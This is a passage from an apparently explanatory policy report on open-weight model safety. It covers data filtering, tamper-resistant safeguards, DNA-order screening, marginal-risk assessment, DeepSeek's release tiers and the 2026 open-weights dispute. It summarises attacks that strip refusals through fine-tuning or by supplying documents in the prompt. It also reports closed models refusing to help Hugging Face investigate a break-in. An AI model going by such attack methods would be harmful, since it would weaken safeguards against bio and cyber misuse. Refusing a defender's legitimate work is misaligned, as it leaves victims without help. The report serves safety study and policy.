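Their filter searched for suspicious terms such as "pathogen". The strong version removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the total. In the last part of training, a weaker version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and keep the ones that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed at that point from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

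It was hard to measure what the filtered models didn't know, because a model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

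They then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models withstood about 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards on the comparison models.

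O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $68 at $2 per chip-hour. Data could be the larger expense. The documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But only one group has to pay for it, because that group could publish the retrained model, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

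#### When the prompt contains the missing information

Filtering training data fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put a summary of the relevant paper in each prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one then answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented the filtered models from doing so. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

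The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That makes the failure less serious but doesn't remove the problem, because a model might explain a paper that a novice could find but not understand.

The same weakness could be useful to the provider of a closed model. The provider could train a filtered model, store the sensitive documents in a database kept apart from the weights, and let the model draw on them only for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model without the dangerous knowledge, unless they also stole the database.

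#### Later results

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that marking individual tokens so the model doesn't learn from them works much better than dropping whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Filtering at this level matters because models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from quotations scattered through English web pages.

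The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios measure how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it would be for an attacker to restore the missing knowledge. In a separate test of hostile fine-tuning, filtering was ten times more resistant than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested.

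The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without this reduction. Casper and colleagues call the filtering ineffective. Wallace and colleagues say only that it "did not lead to easy wins", and suggest that attackers might not gain much by adding biology text back. Halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it, so this result is weak evidence against the stricter filters in the other two studies.

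Filtering training data may be most practical for specialised biological tools. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this protection resists retraining. It trains protein models of several sizes on filtered data and measures the computing needed to restore the abilities that filtering removed.

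Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering training data could limit hacking skills. Filtering seems to work poorly against general behaviors such as abusive language, which a model can produce without having learned any particular facts.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards hold up against tampering, even though the model may still have dangerous knowledge. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. If this worked well, a developer could publish a model that criminals couldn't easily adapt to harmful tasks, while still letting businesses adapt it to ordinary ones.

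*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), an influential early paper on this approach, reported the first method to hold up under the tough testing it used, and concluded that progress was "tractable". Other researchers soon got worse results. O'Brien and colleagues cite two re-evaluations which found that the method struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

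#### Why the early results did not last

A defence can look much stronger when its inventors choose the attacks. Papers on these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but tests by other teams found that the best methods resisted only several hundred. The inventors may have been honest and careful and still missed the attacks that work. A small change in how fast the attacker trains the model, or in the examples used, can decide whether an attack succeeds, and inventors have little reason to keep searching for the change that breaks their defence.

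*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched more systematically. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings each, or 360 attempts per model. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences, including the one from Tamirisa and colleagues. The researchers used the weights that the defences' inventors had published, so mistakes in recreating the defences can't have weakened them.

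At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. Under its worst attack, every model scored above 0.74 while losing no more than 10% on a test of general ability. The 10% limit matters because some attacks damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but gives useless answers.

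These tests concerned refusals, so they don't contradict the better results for filtering. But they show that a developer shouldn't rely on tamper-resistant training to protect a dangerous model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reaches a similar view and says that dozens of training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

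#### Combining the two approaches

The best results of 2025 came from combining filtering with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both defences resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. Filtering provided most of the resistance to retraining, while circuit breaking helped against attacks that put examples or documents in the prompt.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, reasoning that an attacker would then have to correct the errors. This did not clearly improve on filtering. In many cases it even raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess the answers.

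*DETER* (November 2026) tests another way of combining the ideas. The developer keeps the dangerous documents and uses them during pretraining to make the subject harder for the model to learn later. The study rightly compares this with filtering, but the history of tamper resistance is a good reason to wait until other teams have attacked the method before relying on it.

### The day after a leak

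The measures differ greatly in what they still do once outsiders have the weights.

| Measure | What remains after a leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Defenders have a list of what the model can do | New methods make the list out of date |
| Filtered training data | The model still lacks much of the dangerous knowledge | Users can supply documents or retrain the model |
| Tamper-resistant training | A short delay for someone who wants to remove the refusals | Other people can download the result |
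| The provider's filters and account checks | Nothing on the leaked copy | They run on the provider's machines |
| Screening of DNA orders | Works as before | Some suppliers may not screen |
| Repaired software | Works as before | Users may not install the repairs |

Filtering the training data is the most useful of the three measures applied to the model itself, at least for a narrow scientific subject. A worst-case test doesn't prevent misuse, but it shows the provider which abilities its contingency plan needs to cover. Tamper-resistant training is the least useful, because one skilled user can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

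Filtering may never work well for hacking, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Tse and colleagues call this "societal resilience" and list it among four things to consider when judging a model's risk. The same weights are less dangerous, for example, in a country whose hospitals install security updates quickly.

#### Screening DNA orders

Many large DNA suppliers voluntarily compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

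If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders carefully, a determined attacker will look for the tenth. Attackers could also split an order among several companies or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Legally requiring every supplier to screen orders, and giving suppliers a shared way to spot split ones, would therefore help much more than better software at companies that already screen.

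AI can also make screening harder. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening companies need early access to new biological models so they can make such updates before attackers have the models.

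#### Giving defenders a head start

The benefit to defenders of early access to a model depends on how quickly software makers fix flaws. Suppose defenders use a model to find 400 serious flaws, and software makers fix half of the remaining ones every 30 days. About 290 flaws would remain after two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, and 50 after 90 days.

A provider of a closed model should give defenders early access even if it never intends to publish the weights, because defenders would get no warning before a thief used them. Early access can start as soon as the model is good at finding software flaws and continue for as long as the model stays private. Hospitals, water companies and volunteer software projects may also need money and staff, since a maintainer with one free evening a week can do little with a list of 400 flaws.

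Even if defenders use the model only on the provider's machines, a dishonest defender could sell the flaws the model finds. The provider can limit the damage by letting each defender check only its own software.

### What open-weight developers publish

OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is unusually detailed. Wallace and colleagues note that reports on other recent open-weight models estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model can do after someone removes the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without refusals. It also notes that Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models.

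Developers have also said little about how they filter training data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all mentioned removing harmful material. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers that mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked that it worked. Casper and colleagues still described this as a problem in March 2026. Without these details, nobody can tell why filtering seemed to have little effect on gpt-oss but a large effect in *Deep Ignorance*.

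Outsiders have done some of the missing testing, as Anthropic and the British and American government institutes did with Z.ai's models. These tests are valuable, but outsiders usually can't run them until the weights are public, when a bad result can no longer change the decision to release them.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes tests with a service's protections switched off. These could help, but they are only a first step because an attacker can also train the model. A useful public report would therefore state whether the testers removed the model's refusals and trained it for harmful tasks, how much they spent, and which existing models they used for comparison. It could leave out the training recipe, as OpenAI did.

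The report should also say what result would have stopped the release, because a developer that sets this threshold after seeing the scores can make almost any model pass. METR says developers should ideally publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model. If they need to revise a threshold, they could show the new one to the public or to outside reviewers before the tests begin.

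## Deciding which models may be released to everyone

A provider can't count on vetting to keep weights away from determined actors once many people have received them. It can instead publish only the models that would be acceptable for anyone to have, and keep the others on its own machines. To decide which models to publish, it needs to judge how much each would add to the harm people can already do.

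### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the extent to which it increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock might help a burglar, but its marginal risk is close to zero if hundreds of online videos explain the same thing.

One method for estimating marginal risk has six steps. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of audio.

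1. Identify the threat. The company worries about gangs who phone pensioners, pretend to be a grandchild in trouble, and ask for a bank transfer.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Gangs already do this, and with a commercial voice-copying service they succeed in 5% of calls.
3. List the existing defences. Some banks hold large transfers to new accounts for a day, and phone companies block numbers that make too many calls.
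4. Look for evidence of added risk. In a trial, callers who use the new model succeed 5.5% of the time.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition. Banks could hold smaller transfers too, and families could agree on a password.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The volunteers in the trial had no real money at stake, so they may have been less suspicious than usual.

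A gang that makes 1,000 calls would defraud 50 people with the commercial service and 55 with the new model, so the marginal risk is five victims. But the new model is free, and the gang might spend what it saves on making 3,000 calls. It would then defraud 165 people, raising the marginal risk to 115 victims. A company that tested only how convincing the voice sounded would miss most of the added harm.

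Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. This helps explain why people argued so much about open models. Researchers could use "risk" to mean either everything a model could do or only what it added.

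A provider still can't assume that an unmeasured risk is small. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. That judgement no longer holds for a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. They expected such changes because abilities and defences both develop.

The same comparison applies to benefits. If an equally good open model is already available, releasing a second one adds little for users, so a provider can't justify the release by listing everything people do with open models.

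### American policy since 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its advice in July 2024, judging the models by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so. It advised the government to collect evidence about the models, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict models that crossed them.

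This was sensible advice for the models of 2024, but if the government tightens its rules later, it can't retrieve models that companies have already published. Monitoring therefore works only if officials notice a dangerous ability before it appears in an open-weight model. Closed models give them some warning, because they have usually reached new abilities first.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised to support American open models. It also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models, including for Communist Party propaganda.

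According to the marketing news site PPC Land, there were reports in July 2026 that parts of the administration were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. By August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models more generally, and CAISI was testing the leading Chinese ones. CAISI can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that does badly in its tests, but the US government could warn defenders about the model or forbid its own agencies to use it.

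Restrictions on use would affect a lot of ordinary work. *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Day, said that DeepSeek's models had been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 75 million times. Among models released in the previous year, Chinese models had more downloads than those of any other country. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition.

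### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, makes the comparison with existing models a rule for releases. *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the conditions for each tier. A red line in the table is a level of danger the company has decided not to accept.

| Tier | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
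|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | No special approval |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures, tests without safeguards and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, which the company must document |

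According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. A company ethics committee approves models in the middle tier.

The policy is a large change from what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had promised investors five months earlier. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, he said the company would open even its most powerful models. The policy doesn't withdraw any particular model, and it states that openness is not a risk in itself. But DeepSeek's rules now allow it to withhold a leading model.

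#### A model that is ordinary in cyber and leading in biology

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model and tests it in the four areas. The scores below are invented, and higher ones mean more dangerous abilities.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 45 | 80 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological | 72 | 55 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 48 | 65 | L2 |
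| Loss of control | 20 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 43, and the best open-weight scores average about 46. A rule based on averages would put the model in L1 and let DeepSeek publish it. Exame points out that comparing each area separately avoids this mistake, because a model can score below the best open-weight models overall and still be worrying at one task. People who download a model get all of its abilities at once, so its level has to depend on its most dangerous area. DeepSeek would need to document a safety margin in biology before publishing these weights.

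The margin is the gap between the red line and the worst plausible result. Suppose a model crosses the red line if untrained people using it complete more than 40% of a laboratory procedure, tested with a harmless organism. With the safeguards off, they complete 25%. DeepSeek thinks an attacker's extra training could add ten points, and the trial could be wrong by five. The worst plausible result is 40%, which leaves no margin. If DeepSeek had left out the extra training, it would have reported a margin of ten points.

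If DeepSeek can't show a margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. For example, it could retrain the model without documents on dangerous viruses. If the new version scored 50 in biology, it would drop to L1 there, but it would still need the ethics committee's approval because of its manipulation score. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could approve the original model for its website, where it can filter requests.

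This fits the advice in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) to control specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models. Some companies already try to do this. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. Researchers are also trying to train selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published file. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale.

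DeepSeek judges its own results. The Bulgarian report quotes the company as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, and that it documents the safety margin internally. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the analysis was careful or merely convenient for the company. The same report cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety results. DeepSeek would do much better than that by publishing even a two-page summary of each margin.

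### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, by Tse and colleagues, sorts models by the risk that remains after the developer's protective measures. A model is in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone strips its refusals or retrains it, and the developer may then publish the weights. A yellow-zone model's risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as a staged release, a gated download or hosting through an interface. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

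DeepSeek's tiers start with how a model compares with other models, whereas the zones depend on how dangerous it is. GPT-2 was at the global frontier of text generation in 2019, and would presumably have been in L3 for manipulation if the policy had existed then. It was weak by today's standards and belonged in the green zone. The zones also account for who could misuse a model, where people would run it and how well society could cope. A hacking model could therefore move from yellow to green once hospitals installed updates faster, even if no other company had released anything.

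Many of the yellow zone's controls stop working once the weights are public, as its proposers partly acknowledge. Widely shared copies tend to leak, so the developer should keep a yellow-zone model on its own machines or give copies to very few recipients. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access, but restricting a model for two weeks doesn't move it from the yellow zone to the green zone. Tests or better defences could, and Z.ai should have said which of these had changed its assessment.

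*Beyond the binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a similar range of releases. It recommends that developers decide how open a model should be based on demonstrated safety and the context of its use, not ideology or precedent. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety puts the burden of proof on them, while the NTIA put it on whoever wanted a restriction. DeepSeek fully accepts this burden only for its top tier.

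The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are in biology. If nobody can tell whether the invented model would help a novice make a virus, the NTIA's approach would allow its release in the meantime, and the other two would keep the weights private. The NTIA's approach is better for most models, since a university shouldn't have to prove that a small translation model is safe before publishing it. But it is reasonable to ask for proof from the few developers whose models match or exceed the best open-weight model in a dangerous area.

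### Baselines that move

A rule that compares each model only with the latest ones can let a lot of risk build up over successive releases. Suppose each release raises the risk of serious misuse by 5%, which its developer considers too little to matter. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

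Defences can offset some of the growth. If they improve enough between releases to cut the risk by 3% each time, the risk rises by about 20% over the ten releases instead of 63%. If they cut it by 5% each time, the risk falls slightly. A developer therefore can't decide whether another 5% is acceptable without knowing how well defenders kept up with earlier releases. It should compare a new model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date, such as two years ago, as well as with last month's best.

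DeepSeek's middle tier creates another problem. Suppose DeepSeek keeps the invented model's weights private because it scored 72 in biology when the best closed model scored 70. Six months later a closed model reaches 85. The invented model is now behind the frontier, so it drops to L2, where DeepSeek no longer has to document a safety margin. But people who want to make a virus are no closer to having an unprotected model that scores 72, since the new closed model has filters and account checks. Progress in closed models has loosened the rule without reducing the marginal risk. (DeepSeek would still have to analyse the red lines and approve the release, so the ethics committee could catch this.)

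A leak or theft could also change the tiers. Suppose thieves post the closed model that scored 70 in biology. If DeepSeek counted it as the strongest open-weight model, another model that scored 60 would fall from L2 to L1. This makes some sense, because anyone willing to use the stolen file already has the more dangerous ability. But officially releasing the weaker model would still give more people its abilities, because it would add legal copies, cheap hosting and instructions for beginners.

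Counting stolen models would also mean that one company's poor security lowered the standard for the others. A provider should leave a leaked or stolen model out of the baseline until someone has checked how many people are using it. For the worst harms, it shouldn't use a moving baseline. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would be unacceptable to release even if it were slightly worse than one already public, because a second source makes the ability harder to contain.

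### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The reports about possible limits on Chinese models started a public argument between Anthropic and much of the rest of the American technology industry. On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and a later copy lists more than 250, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. On 2 August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Anthropic was missing (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website.

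#### The case for open weights

The letter makes three economic claims. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Competition between many developers lowers prices and extends to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers can keep their data and any improvements they make, and aren't locked into one supplier.

These claims are plausible, and Amodei agrees with most of them. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that open-weight developers usually can't see how people use their models, so they miss feedback that closed providers use to improve theirs. Customers also adapt open models in many different ways, which makes it harder to save money by serving everyone the same model.

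The research benefits are easier to demonstrate. Access to weights let O'Brien and colleagues test whether the effects of filtering training data survive an attack, and let *TamperBench* attack 21 models. Kapoor and colleagues describe another study that used a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including the abuse they write. A closed provider's filters would have suppressed much of that abuse.

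Open weights can also protect political freedom. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had been trained to avoid because of Chinese censorship, and published the new weights. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if the weights had been closed. A journalist who runs a model on her own computer also leaves no record with a provider that her government could demand. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June wouldn't switch her copy off. Governments can also use open weights to build censorship or surveillance tools, though many could train their own models instead.

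The letter's safety argument is more doubtful. It admits that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that many outside researchers will find flaws sooner. Its main evidence is the history of open-source software, which runs most of the internet.

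The comparison with software is weak in two ways. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read 753 billion weights and understand what they do. A repair to open-source software also protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker will keep using the flawed version of a model after a repaired one is released.

#### Hugging Face and the needs of defenders

The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. The best evidence came that same month, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because closed American models refused to help. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that OpenAI had made the models that carried out the attack less likely to refuse requests, and that it took about ten days to identify the problem. Hugging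 Face therefore had less access to capable tools than OpenAI, which operated the attacking models.

The case is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights. Emergency access to a hosted model could have met the same need, but Hugging Face had no such arrangement that worked in time, and an open-weight model was available immediately. Running it locally also kept evidence about the attack away from other companies.

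Attackers could download GLM-5.2 too, so the case doesn't tell us which side gains more from open weights. It would help to know how many attacks the model aided and how many it stopped, but nobody has those figures. Mishcon de Reya suggests tiered access with real accountability for people who do authorised security work. That would help companies a provider has vetted, but not the many small victims who learn they need help only on the day of an attack.

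#### Amodei's reply

Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so this danger is the same whether or not Chinese companies publish their weights.

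His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights can carry more risk here because people can't monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, since the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a good argument, and it applies to any ban on legitimate use of a file that criminals can still download.

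Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- stricter controls on the sale and smuggling of chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

The first two would also affect open weights. If they worked, Chinese companies would have weaker models to publish, so people who rely on free Chinese models would lose some capability even without a ban. Amodei expects this and counts it as an indirect safety benefit.

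He disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. Like the letter, he supports this with reasoning rather than measurements. But vaccinating people does take longer than updating software, which can be done overnight.

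#### Where the two sides still disagree

Both sides reject a general ban, and both want targeted action against unlawful copying from closed models. The letter also praises rigorous evaluation. They disagree mostly about what happens when a model fails a mandatory test, which Amodei's post doesn't specify. A closed provider that fails can add filters and account checks, then test the service again. An open-weight developer can't rely on filters or account checks, so it may have to withhold the weights. A mandatory test with a pass mark would therefore ban some open-weight models in practice, even if the rule didn't mention them.

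That can still be the right rule for a model that fails badly, and it is much narrower than banning open weights as a category. The signatories have reason to ask who sets the pass mark. Mishcon de Reya approves of Amodei's plan to exempt less capable models from small developers and universities, but argues that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. It also notes that a large company can more easily afford testing than a small open-source team can.

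Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, including in China. He considers this possible for biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten China too. DeepSeek's policy, published four months later, makes that a little more believable. It covers biological risk and includes testing models without safeguards, but no outside body can yet enforce it.

#### Commercial interests

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains when the release of competing free models is delayed, and action against distillation would protect its products. It also sells to the US government, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions, so it has a reason to describe Chinese models as a national danger. The firm finds it hard to reconcile the complaint about distillation with the lawsuits accusing the industry of training on pirated books.

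The signatories have commercial interests of their own. Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out the computers on which people run open models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups that would rather not pay for closed models, and companies such as Uber and Spotify would save money if AI became cheaper. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but also publish open ones, so their interests are mixed. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Neither side's word should settle how dangerous a particular model is, but independent tests of that model could.

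### What a few months' delay is worth

Restricting a dangerous open-weight model mostly delays misuse. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities. People who want to misuse a new ability can therefore expect to download a model that has it within about half a year of its appearance in a closed model, unless open-weight developers hold it back. Mishcon de Reya accepts that closed weights "may buy time" but doubts that they change the long-term outcome.

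Delaying the release of a model's weights can prevent a lot of damage if defenders use the time to repair software. Suppose a new hacking model would cause $300 million of damage in its first month in public hands, and defenders with early access to a similar closed model can repair software fast enough to cut the monthly damage by a fifth every month. If the weights are public from the start, the total damage is $1.5 billion. If they come out four months later, defenders will have already cut the first month's damage to about $123 million, and the total is about $614 million, which is about $886 million less.

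Honest users also lose four months of the model's benefits. If those are worth $150 million a month, the delay costs $600 million and is still worthwhile. But if defenders have no early access, they start repairs only when the weights come out. The damage still totals $1.5 billion, only later, and users have lost $600 million without any reduction in damage. A government that delays open weights without giving hospitals and software maintainers access to closed models could easily do more harm than good.

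Four months is enough for some repairs. It covers the 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers to fix a flaw, plus a month for users to install the update. A bank could check its main systems with a closed model and fix the worst flaws. A water company whose pumps run on 20-year-old software probably couldn't replace them in that time, but it could disconnect them from the internet.

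One company acting alone may not delay attackers by the full four months. If DeepSeek withholds a model and a competitor publishes an equally good one six weeks later, attackers wait only six weeks. The delay is longest when the model is far ahead of other open-weight models, which is also when its marginal risk is highest. DeepSeek's tiers are sensible in this respect, because they set the strictest requirements where withholding the weights is most effective. Measures that slow competitors, such as action against distillation, would also lengthen the delay.

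A gap of a few months is much less useful against biological threats. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, even with enormous public funding, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. In four months, defenders could improve the screening of DNA orders, but they couldn't prepare a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. Every developer capable of building a model with the ability to help create such threats would have to keep that ability out of public weights for years.
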